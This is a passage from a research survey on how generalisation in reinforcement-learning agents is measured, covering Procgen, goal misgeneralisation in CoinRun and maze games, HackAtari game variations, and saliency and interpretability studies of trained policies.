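The figure of 4,000 levels is not a general threshold, because the test score also depends on the network. A deeper network scored higher than the original on new levels at every size of training set. Results can also change with the game. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder version with coins scattered across the level, agents again overfitted with up to about 4,000 training levels, but beyond a certain point adding levels also raised the training score. Cobbe and colleagues think this happened because larger sets contain more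 easy levels, where an agent can learn basic skills. Training on more levels can therefore improve an agent's play on both training and new levels, which the generalisation gap alone does not measure.

The coin was always at the far right, so the curve measures only how much agents memorised particular levels, not whether they had learned to look for the coin.

### Procgen and its results in 2025 and 2026

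Procgen applies the same approach to 16 arcade-style games. Kirk and colleagues explain that in the easy setting, an agent trains on 200 levels of one game for 25 million steps and is then tested on the full range of levels the generator can produce. The CoinRun curve suggests that 200 levels are few enough for an agent to memorise, so the protocol is useful for comparing methods that try to prevent memorisation.

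Papers that report Procgen results do not all test on held-out levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on the first 200 levels and tests only on later ones. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) also trains on 200 levels per game, but its main Procgen scores come from those same levels, so they measure how well the agents learned but not how well they perform on new levels.

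Recent agents still score much lower on new levels than on training levels. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) scored agents on a scale from 0 (random play) to 1 (the best possible play). Most of their agents scored about 0.9 on the 200 training levels. On new levels, the standard network scored at most 0.527, while the best agent, which used a modified network called Impoola, reached 0.674, about a quarter below its score on the training levels.

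The standard network turns its map of visual features into a long list, so the layer that takes this list as input grows rapidly with image size. Impoola first averages each feature over the whole image, which keeps that layer small. Its best result came from a wide network and images 112 pixels across, instead of the usual 64. The largest gains were in games with small or distant objects.

The games' layouts and rules were the same at every resolution, so some of the earlier loss on new levels must have come from images that were too coarse. This illustrates Kirk and colleagues' objection to seeds. A new Procgen level changes both the layout and the appearance, so one test score cannot show whether the agent struggled to work out the route or to see it.

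Klein, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported a test score of 0.40 after the same 25 million steps. Their agent represents situations in hyperbolic space, whose volume grows exponentially with distance and which may suit decisions that keep branching. A network with ordinary geometry and the same stabilising techniques scored 0.35. This comparison is informative because the two agents were otherwise similar. Comparing 0.40 with Trumpp and colleagues' 0.674 is less useful because the two teams used different networks and settings.

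Averages also hide large differences between games. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) describes Maze and Heist as the hardest Procgen games for generalisation, and notes that for a long time methods did only slightly better than a random walk. In both games the agent has to find its way through a new maze, so structural shift is a large part of the problem.

### Adding a second warehouse layout

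If training variety matters, the kind of layout may matter as well as the number of layouts. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Müller (2025) trained policies for simulated warehouse robots that had to reach their destinations without blocking one another. He tested each policy on four layouts: a warehouse with blocks of shelves, a version of it with dead ends, a warehouse with slanted "fishbone" aisles, and a production hall. The tests used 1,000 episodes per layout, with random starts and destinations.

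The total amount of training was the same for all the policies in this comparison, which used PPO.

| Training layouts | Average success on the four test layouts | Test layouts also used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Production hall | 34.3% | 1 |
| Production hall and fishbone warehouse | 57.9% | 2 |
| Production hall and three layouts with frequent deadlocks | 9.7% | 1 |

With a second learning algorithm, adding the fishbone warehouse raised success from 47.1% to 61.9%. Müller concludes that generalisation depends more on the structural variety of the layouts than on the amount of training. He warns that he trained each policy with only one random seed, and calls the trends "empirical indications rather than conclusive evidence".

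The averages are also hard to interpret because they mix familiar and unfamiliar layouts. Adding the fishbone warehouse to training made one of the four test layouts familiar. Success on that layout could have risen from 0% to 100%, which would have added 25 points to the average without any improvement elsewhere, and the actual rise was 23.6 points. Some transfer to unseen layouts did occur, because perfect success on both training layouts would contribute only 50 of the 57.9 points. However, the averages do not show that adding the second layout improved performance on the layouts that remained unseen.

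The 9.7% result may not be mainly a failure of transfer either. Even if that policy had failed on every other layout, its success rate in the production hall, where it had trained, would have been only 38.8%. It had therefore not learned one of its own training layouts well, possibly because the fixed training budget had to cover four layouts instead of one. Separate scores for seen and unseen layouts, from several training runs, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

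### Changing the rules by a measured amount

It is hard to say how different a fishbone warehouse is from a production hall. Noise injection avoids this problem by changing an environment's transition probabilities by a chosen amount. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, applied it to small versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout that they had built themselves. They listed every state the game could reach, calculated the probability of each transition, and then added random noise:

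$$T_\delta(s'|s,a)=\frac{|S|\,T(s'|s,a)+\delta_{s'}}{|S|+\sum_{s''}\delta_{s''}}$$

Here $T$ is the original transition function, $|S|$ is the number of states, and each $\delta$ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. In a game with 100 states, if the noise terms roughly cancel, a draw of 0.1 gives a previously impossible transition a probability of about 0.001, so a ghost might occasionally jump to a square it couldn't reach before. The researchers used a low and a high noise setting, and drew new noise before each game.

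Bono and colleagues trained one agent without noise and another in the noisy game, then tested both in the noisy game. In many of the games, the agent that trained without noise scored higher, even though the other had practised under the test conditions. They compare this to a tennis player learning the basic strokes indoors before playing in the wind.

The result also held under more meaningful changes to the rules. Agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against the teleporting ones. But the agent trained without noise tended to do worse when the two agents had explored different combinations of states and actions, just as a tennis player who never faces a smash indoors won't know how to return one.

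These experiments mainly used tabular agents, which store a separate value for each state and action instead of using a neural network. Each agent trained for only 1,000 episodes. The researchers averaged results over 500 agents, so even a small difference could be statistically significant. Bono and colleagues leave open whether their conclusions extend to deep reinforcement learning and real environments.

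Transition noise represents only one kind of change to an environment. It spreads small probabilities over many transitions, while a new wall changes a few transitions completely. An agent that tolerates an occasional unexpected jump may still be unable to find a way round the wall.

### Allowing for chance

Two agents trained by the same method can end up with different policies, because their initial weights and training experience vary randomly. Testing one policy for thousands of episodes gives a precise score for that policy but is weak evidence of how a policy from another training run would score. The training run should therefore be the unit of analysis, so five runs with 1,000 test episodes each provide five independent results for the method, not 5,000.

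The choice of test levels also introduces chance. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compared two networks on Heist using three random draws of held-out levels. The trained policies were the same each time, but the p-value for the difference in their test scores ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. The difference was therefore significant at the usual 0.05 level on at least one draw but not on all three. Keshari's solution is to fix the random draws in advance and average each run's scores over all three before comparing runs.

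Using more test levels also helps, but it takes more resources. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) gives this as one reason to look for other ways to evaluate agents. It proposes using a "certificate", a function learned from demonstrations on a few tasks, to judge how an agent behaves on other tasks.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain a score is. Trumpp and colleagues trained with five random seeds per game and Klein and colleagues with six. Both teams calculated intervals by bootstrapping, which resamples the observed results many times to see how much the summary score varies. Their summary score was the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so one unusual run has little influence. But the lowest quarter may contain the games in which agents fail on new layouts, so scores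 for individual games are still necessary in tests of generalisation.

Researchers can also bias a result by how they choose which version of a policy to report. Training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved copies of the policy, whose test scores go up and down. If researchers pick the checkpoint with the highest test score, they have used the test levels to select the policy, and part of its apparent success is luck. It is safer to commit to the final checkpoint in advance or to choose one using a third set of levels.

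A less obvious problem is that some reported scores don't describe any single checkpoint. Keshari examined the code behind twelve Procgen projects and found that six report a running average over test episodes collected during training, which combines results from several versions of the policy. All six calculate the training score in a matching way, so the comparison between the two scores is fair, but neither score measures the finished agent.

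### Comparing with random play

A test score means little unless we know what an agent could achieve by chance. Keshari measured the average return of a policy that picks actions at random, on the same levels and with the same procedure as the trained agents. In Heist, an agent earns 10 for completing a level and 0 otherwise.

| Policy in Heist | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 3.54 | 3.15 |
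| PPO after 8 million steps | 4.42 | 2.88 |
| PPO after 25 million steps | 6.94 | 3.00 |

The longer runs also used more copies of the game in parallel, so training time was not the only difference. Still, the agents became much better at their training levels without any measurable gain on new ones, and the generalisation gap grew from 1.54 to 3.94. Scores on new levels were indistinguishable from chance in both the shorter and the longer runs. There was therefore no sign of a transferable skill in either, and the wider gap does not show that one deteriorated.

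An agent's score can also depend on how the tester chooses actions from its policy, a detail that papers often leave out. A policy usually assigns a probability to each action, and the tester can either sample from these probabilities or always take the most likely action. In the game Miner, the trained agents averaged 5.93 on new levels with sampling, about five times the 1.17 earned by random play. When the same agents always took the most likely action, they averaged 0.60, about half the random score.

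Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes its most likely action can repeat a mistake indefinitely, while sampling its actions adds some randomness that lets it escape. Ghosh and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which an agent keeps pushing at a door that will not open. The experiments do not prove this explanation, and sampling isn't always better. In Fruitbot, always taking the most likely action raised the score from 22.89 to 25.79. Testers therefore need to report how the agent chose its actions and use the same method on training and test levels.

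Beating random play is a low bar, because in some games even a policy that cannot see the screen can do it. Keshari's agents also trained for only 8 million steps, which is short by Procgen standards, and their average test score was only 0.19 on the usual scale. The Heist result does not rule out other methods generalising in that game, and Trumpp and colleagues found that sharper images helped there.

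### Telling harder levels from failed transfer

A low test score can also mean that the test levels are harder than the training levels. Suppose a policy trained on small mazes solves 95% of small mazes and 60% of large ones. If an agent trained on large mazes solves 62% of new large mazes, size explains most of the drop. If it solves 95%, the first policy has failed to transfer what it learned. Cobbe and colleagues' agent with unlimited training levels served as this kind of reference for CoinRun.

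Müller's tests with more robots show why such a reference is useful. Müller tested policies trained with four robots on larger groups, a form of extrapolation. In the warehouse with blocks of shelves, PPO kept a high success rate with up to eight robots, then declined and failed completely beyond seventeen. Two conventional planning algorithms, which had no training to transfer, also failed completely, one beyond eight robots and the other beyond thirteen. Crowding clearly made the task harder for every method. Comparing PPO's results with those of a policy trained with, say, twelve robots would show how much of its decline came from the unfamiliar number of robots.

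The score of an agent trained under the test conditions isn't an upper limit, as Bono and colleagues' noisy games show. The agent may do badly because those conditions make learning difficult. If it and the transferred agent both score poorly, researchers need another reference, such as a planner that knows the rules or an agent with much more training, to tell whether the levels are hard to solve or only hard to learn from.

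## Changing one feature to find what the agent relied on

When an agent fails in a new maze that differs from the training mazes in many ways, researchers can narrow down the cause by changing only one feature of a level at a time. For example, if keeping right always led to the exit in training, they can move only the exit so that "keep right" and "find the exit" lead to different places. The agent's path then indicates which rule it follows.

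Witty and colleagues altered game states in this way in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and found that deep Q-networks made poor decisions in states only slightly different from those they usually reached. This showed that the networks were brittle, but not what they had learned in place of the intended strategy. To find that out, researchers need a change that would make two specific strategies lead to different actions.

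### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues changed one feature of CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent runs from left to right past obstacles and monsters. They trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, they put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still dodged the hazards and reached the right-hand end, but they generally ignored the coin.

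An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes, because the coin often lies in its path. To account for this, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would have touched an invisible coin. Their agents touched the real coin more often than that, so seeing it may have had some influence. Shah and colleagues found no clear sign of this influence in a replication with ten training runs, a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. Their agents earned nearly the same return whether or not the coin was visible.

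Without a control of this kind, the test score can mislead. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained another agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a comparison agent that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got the coin in 55.50%. The researchers think the trained agent gained its extra 3.63 percentage points by avoiding monsters and lava and by getting stuck less often. That is plausible, because an agent that survives longer will pass more coins. They also show the trained agent jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lies behind it.

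Armstrong and colleagues then tried to correct the agent's goal with ACE, a proprietary algorithm. ACE compared the training levels with 50 altered levels, for which it received no rewards, and produced two candidate goals that corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. After a person chose the coin goal, the agent trained to pursue it on altered levels and then got the coin in 71.70% of new ones. Because the agent had practised on altered levels, this is not zero-shot generalisation. Other researchers cannot easily check what produced the gain, since the algorithm is not public.

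The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agents might have learned to seek the wall rather than to get the coin or run right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and carried on to the right.

The researchers trained the agent with PPO, which also trains a critic to estimate how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall. When the researchers compared images with and without a coin, the coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. The policy and the critic had therefore learned to rely on different things, even though they had trained together on the same levels.

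### How much variety breaks the habit

Every training level had rewarded the agents for running right. Langosco and colleagues tried placing the coin at random in some levels, so that running right would sometimes fail. When they did this in only 2% of the training levels, the agents ran past the coin much less often in the test, and placing it at random more often helped further. Two per cent of 100,000 levels is still 2,000, which is a lot of examples. Because the agents had met random coin placement before the test, this experiment doesn't show that they could handle an entirely new kind of arrangement.

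Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last 20% of each training level, then tested agents with the coin anywhere in the level. The agents collected it even in parts of the level where it had never appeared during training. This small variation was enough to make the coin a better guide than the direction of travel, and the agents learned to follow it.

In the cheese maze, agents had learned to go to the upper right corner. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This may be because going to the corner still brought them close enough to find the cheese with a short search.

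The variety has to produce levels in which the habit loses the agent reward. How many such levels a given change produces depends on the game, so these results do not support a general rule that a small amount of variety is enough. The agents in CoinRun had already trained on a huge variety of obstacles and terrain, but none of it gave them a reason to look for the coin.

### Keys that were worth collecting

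In the coin and cheese experiments, the researchers made one feature correlate perfectly with the goal. Keys and Chests, another maze game from Langosco and colleagues, has a less artificial correlation. The agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. The rules were the same in training and testing, but the training mazes contained twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had the opposite ratio.

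With five keys and ten chests, every key can open a chest, so an agent that collects keys and visits chests does very well. With ten keys and five chests, half the keys are worthless, but the agents still went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying.

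Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may learn to pursue keys because they pick up keys more often than they open chests, which makes keys an easier target to learn. The detour lowers the agent's discounted return because it delays the reward for the last chest. The agent still opens chests, but it puts too much weight on keys, which were scarce in training.

A similar imbalance can arise when only the episode length changes. Shah and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent gains 1 point for an apple and loses 1 for colliding with a monster. Picking up a shield earns nothing, but an agent carrying one destroys the next monster it meets. Some agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present and shields were therefore useful. In a test of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which meant they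 collected fewer apples.

Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced a world without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. This makes it unlikely that the longer test was simply too hard. The agents trained on short episodes had received points for apples and never for shields, so they had some information that could have distinguished the two goals. But training put little pressure on them to use it, because preferring shields worked well throughout their episodes.

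### Another random seed, another goal

Chance in training can affect which goal an agent pursues as well as how well it scores. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek returned to the maze agent that had trained to reach a yellow line and then chose a yellow gem over a red line. They first noticed that the original game shrinks each image to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent sees it, which made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. An agent that seemed to prefer yellow may sometimes have seen only one of the objects.

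Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects so that both were always visible, used small mazes without dead ends, and trained 100 agents. The training runs differed only in their random seed, which determined the network's initial weights and the particular levels. They then tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so visibility did not fully explain the preference. A few went for each object equally often.

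When the line was green, many agents now preferred the line, while others trained by the same procedure preferred the yellow gem. Most of them still navigated well, so they were competent agents with different goals. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random.

The likely cause is how computers store colour. Each image has red, green and blue channels, and a yellow object is bright in both red and green. An agent can learn to find the yellow line through either channel and do equally well in training. A green line will look familiar to an agent that relies on green, while the yellow gem is the better match for one that relies on red. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek retrained the agents against a black background and offered them a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly. These choices accounted for a little over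 half of the variation in how strongly the same agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line.

The channel explanation is evidently incomplete, because one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. The researchers also trained 512 agents to reach a white line and found behaviour that occurred in only one agent. For example, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line but still navigated well. An experiment with five or ten training runs would be unlikely to produce such an agent.

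Some results are less sensitive to the seed. Langosco and colleagues report consistent behaviour across several seeds in each of their experiments. Chance probably matters more when two cues are about equally easy to learn, as red and green are, than when one is much easier.

### Making Atari games easier

A lower score may only mean that a level has become harder, so Blüml and colleagues tested agents mainly on changes that make games easier. If people do at least as well after a change but a trained agent does much worse, increased difficulty is an unlikely explanation. The researchers' collection, HackAtari, contains 224 variations of 33 Atari games. The games' source code is not available, so the researchers made their changes by overwriting values in the console's memory while a game ran.

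Pong is the clearest example. Two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball up and down, so the opponent's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Delfosse and colleagues reported in 2024 that agents learn to use the opponent's position to decide where to move. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's decision, had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so someone looking at one could easily have concluded that the agent was following the ball.

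In the altered game, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball moves as before, so the game should be no harder. Scores range from −21 to 21. The PPO agents' average score fell from 18 to −15, and the DQN agents' fell from 19 to −15. The average for IMPALA agents, which use a larger network and a training method designed to run on many machines at once, fell only from 9 to 6. They played the original game less well than the others, but evidently depended much less on the opponent's movements.

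Blüml and colleagues tested people on one variation of each of 15 games. The table gives average scores before and after the change for six of the games.

| Game | Change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway | All cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or falling coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
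| Frostbite | Floating ice blocks line up and stay still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball turn red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

IMPALA was the most robust of the agents that play from pixels, but it still lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games. On a wider set of 17 games, its average on the altered versions was still above the level of expert human players. The average stayed high because it is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest quarter of the scores, and because IMPALA did extremely well in some of the other games.

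Even a tiny change in layout can lower an agent's score. One variation of Space Invaders moves the player's shields three pixels to the right, which many people would not notice. The DQN agents' score fell from 4,173 to 475, whereas the PPO agents lost less than a fifth of theirs. Whether an agent relies on an object's exact position therefore depends on the training method as well as the game.

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive information about objects instead of the ordinary image. One kind receives only a mask that marks where the objects are. Turning the paddle and ball red in Breakout barely changed its score, which went from 259 to 256. Another kind, called SCoBots, applies decision trees to a list of objects and their properties. Its performance fell the least overall, by about 20%, and fell by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games.

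Giving agents object information did not solve the problem when the gameplay changed. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey while monkeys attack her, and every object-based agent scored zero when the monkeys and coconuts were removed. These agents were unlikely to have been confused by a new colour or texture. Some had trained for only 40 million frames instead of 200 million, so their scores do not allow a fair comparison of the two approaches, but fully trained agents failed too.

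### The comparison with people

Participants in the human study practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. The paper reports 128 participants in its description of the method and 134 in its results. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study, and the researchers kept 128 after removing those who had technical trouble or had stopped playing. With 15 games, that is eight or nine people per game.

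People's scores rose in 13 of the games, often by a lot. This is good evidence that the altered versions are playable and that most are not harder. It is weaker evidence about how people and agents compare in zero-shot generalisation, because the agents could not learn during the test, whereas people had 15 minutes to discover what had changed and adjust. The sample instruction page for Freeway even told players that all the cars would be stopped.

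Everyone also played the original version first, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. People were beginners at most of these games, so they had far more room to improve than an agent that had trained for 200 million frames. A second group that continued to play the original game for the last 15 minutes would have shown how much of the gain came from practice alone.

Ms. Pac-Man is the most relevant case for structural shift because it is the only one of the 15 games in which the test replaced the maze. It is also the game in which people got noticeably worse, with their average score falling from 997 to 674. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change adds two police cars that constantly chase the player but increases the reward for a robbery.

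Blüml and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline in Ms. Pac-Man. The game is complex and stressful, so people may have been tired by the time they reached the new maze. Most players' scores had already dropped slightly between practice and the first test, when the maze had not yet changed. Alternatively, people may have learned a safe route through the original maze that was no use in the new one. The researchers call this overfitting, and it would be much the same failure as an agent memorising a path.

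The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations from a third, that the new maze is harder. Having some people play the new maze first, or training agents on it from the start, would help. As a rough check, random play scored 202 in the new maze and 244 in the old one, which suggests at most a modest difference in difficulty. So few people played that the size of the human decline is also very uncertain.

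People lost a smaller share of their performance than the agents. Calculated from average scores after subtracting the score of random play, the losses were about 37% for people, 87% for the IMPALA agents and 98% for the PPO agents. But IMPALA's 631 points in the new maze were close to people's 674, and MDQN, a variant of DQN, scored 1,412, about twice as many as people. The agents had lost most of the advantage they gained from long practice on one maze, but some still played as well as a beginner.

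Blüml and colleagues conclude that the study supports treating all 15 variations as simplifications. That seems too strong for Ms. Pac-Man, since people did worse in the new maze and nothing about it is obviously easier. The other games show that agents can fail when a game gets easier, but the result for a new layout is less clear.

### What a fall in the score establishes

When a researcher changes one feature and the score falls, the agent's success must have depended on that feature or on something that changed with it. The agent may have pursued the wrong goal, had a skill that worked only in familiar conditions, or failed to recognise an unfamiliar image. Blüml and colleagues describe the agents in their study as misaligned with the intended task, but the scores alone do not justify that description in every game.

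In the game River Raid, changing the colours reduced the pixel-based PPO agents' score from 16,186 to 368, well below the 1,476 that random play earned. The agents that saw only object masks kept scoring close to 7,900. The rules and layout were the same, so the pixel-based agents probably could no longer make sense of the image, and they may have had the right goal throughout.

Kangaroo is harder to interpret. Punching monkeys earns points, and Blüml and colleagues note that agents put this ahead of rescuing the joey. With no monkeys to fight, an agent would score nothing if it had learned the wrong goal, staying to fight, or if it lacked a skill because it had never learned the route to the joey. Starting the agent one ladder away from the joey would help distinguish these explanations. If it climbed up, that would be strong evidence that reaching the joey was one of its goals.

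The result may also depend on how the researcher makes the change. HackAtari contains more than one version of Freeway with stationary cars. In the version that people played, the PPO agents scored 8 and the IMPALA agents 35. In another, named for cars stopped at the edge, the PPO agents scored 39 and the IMPALA agents 11. Used alone, the two versions would have led to opposite conclusions about which agents rely on moving traffic, so the position of the stopped cars evidently matters too.

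The same change can cause different problems in different agents. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a blue one, some agents headed efficiently for the yellow gem, while others lost much of their ability to navigate. A blue line is dark in both the red and green channels, which make up yellow, so it may have been an unfamiliar obstacle to some agents and almost invisible to others. An average over all 100 agents would have hidden this difference.

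The coin experiment supports a stronger conclusion because the researchers had evidence beyond the score. The agents crossed difficult levels safely, so they had kept their skills. They ended up in a predictable place, which a confused agent would be unlikely to do. Making the coin invisible had little or no effect, and making the wall passable ruled out one rival explanation. Together, these findings show that "run right", not "get the coin", predicts the agents' behaviour on new levels.

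Langosco and colleagues tested whether their formal criterion for separating goal-directed agents from "devices" could make this distinction automatically. They constructed paths in a 20 × 20 grid for an agent that always walks to the old goal position and for one that can follow only one route and otherwise moves at random. The method gave the first agent a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed and the second 0.07.

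The method worked on clear examples that the researchers had designed themselves. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments and that it is hard to choose a sensible range of possible goals. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the criterion also does not specify what counts as low reward in the test. This matters for the CoinRun agent that got the coin in 59.13% of levels, because its score looks low only when compared with that of an agent that is not looking for the coin.

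Newer tools make it easier to try more changes. *JAXtari* (2026) rebuilds Atari games from scratch, so researchers can edit the rules directly instead of altering the original games' memory. It keeps games that professional developers designed for people, which reduces the risk that researchers will invent a game to produce the failure they expect. Researchers still choose the alterations, and Blüml and colleagues warn that agents could eventually overfit to a popular set of them. Performance drops in different variations are also hard to compare because they have no common scale of difficulty.

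Researchers also have to suspect a correlation before they can break it. If a policy is simple enough to read, reading it can suggest which features to change. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains a policy in the form of a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about what the agent sees. Its training level always had the goal in the top right corner and the lava in the same place. The tree solved that level, but its questions showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. The next step was therefore to build levels with the goal and the lava in other places. Most of the agents in these experiments use large neural networks, which have no such questions to read.

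## Examining the network and the environment's design

Researchers who don't already suspect a particular shortcut can study the trained network to see what drives its decisions. They can also inspect the environment for regularities an agent could exploit. Both approaches mostly produce hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by changing the levels, for example by moving the coin in CoinRun.

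### Saliency maps

Saliency maps are importance maps like those of the Pong agents, usually drawn as heat maps over the screen. One method blurs a small patch of the image, runs the network on the result, and measures how much its preferences between actions change, then repeats this across the screen to fill in the map. Other methods calculate the network's sensitivity to each pixel, or paint over one object at a time.

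In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) made saliency maps for an agent that earned reward for moving right through a level of Sonic the Hedgehog. The maps highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen and background objects such as clouds. The game is deterministic, so the timer was a good guide to the agent's progress.

To test this suspicion, the researchers trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, which includes the timer. It still reached the target training score of 5,000. When they blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average score on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The scoreboard was probably a small part of the problem, since the improvement was only about 10%.

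Few researchers had followed up their saliency maps in this way. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used such maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and agents often open a tunnel through it. A saliency map can highlight the area around the tunnel, which suggests, according to a popular claim, that the agent is aiming for it. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks sideways, and found that the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern, so the tunnel's salience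 depended heavily on its position.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. These changes had different effects on the agent's return but hardly changed the score's salience. They also expected an enemy to become more salient as it approached the player, but found no meaningful relationship between distance and salience, even when they changed the enemies' positions directly.

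One reason for these problems is that blurring or masking creates images the game would never produce, so the network's response to them may be poor evidence of how it plays. Saliency maps also show which parts of an image influence the agent, but not how the agent uses them. A bright patch over a maze's exit could mean that the agent is heading there or that it uses the exit as a landmark. This is why the Pong maps did not reveal the agents' shortcut.

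Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful as an exploratory tool but cannot explain behaviour on their own. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes their use in reinforcement learning as mainly exploratory, and tracks an agent's attention throughout training to make this use more systematic. This could help researchers see when a shortcut develops, but they would still need to change the game to confirm it.

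### One maze network with two goals

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the cheese-maze agents from Langosco and colleagues' experiments. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner, so the researchers looked for features of the maze that predicted which it would do.

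They kept only mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at some point, which they called the decision square. They also removed mazes with the cheese in its training region. In the roughly 5,000 mazes that remained, always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese was correct 71.4% of the time. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a set of features. It used three distances:

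- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese.

The regression predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy on mazes that were not used to fit it. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. This is strange for an agent navigating a maze, because cheese on the far side of a wall can be close in a straight line but many steps away. Cheese that appears close on the screen seems to attract the agent.

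The regression could use only features that someone had measured, and it still got more than a sixth of the choices wrong, so Mini and colleagues looked inside the network. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 of these channels, high values marked the position of the cheese.

The researchers tested whether the network used these channels by replacing the channels' values with values from another maze. When the other maze had its cheese in a different place, the agent's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the action changed in 11%. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's position, but something else about the maze also affects them.

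Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by changing one of the 32,768 numbers in that layer. When they set a value in one cheese channel to 5.5, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze. This worked less well for targets far from the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked a little better, but moving the real cheese was more effective than either edit. The network must therefore have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

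The researchers also recorded how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this difference from the network's activity made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding it a second time did not make the agent more likely to do so, so these edits evidently don't just raise or lower the strength of a goal.

The study shows that the agent learned to pursue both the cheese and the corner, and that the layout of the maze affects which it chooses, so "go to the corner" is too simple a description. However, the researchers already knew about the corner bias from the earlier experiment, and explaining a known bias in detail is easier than finding an unknown one.

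An alternative is to train a policy that people can read from the start, like the decision tree in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*. Reading the tree's questions had suggested that the agent would get stuck if the goal or lava moved, and it did. Retraining on randomised levels produced a tree that solved them and was still readable. Converting a finished network into a tree is less reliable because the conversion may lose information and produce a slightly different policy.

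### Plans inside Sokoban agents

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible to finish. Researchers have studied a network called DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), which plays the game well although it has no built-in model of the game's rules. The network has several layers with memory and runs through them several times before each move.

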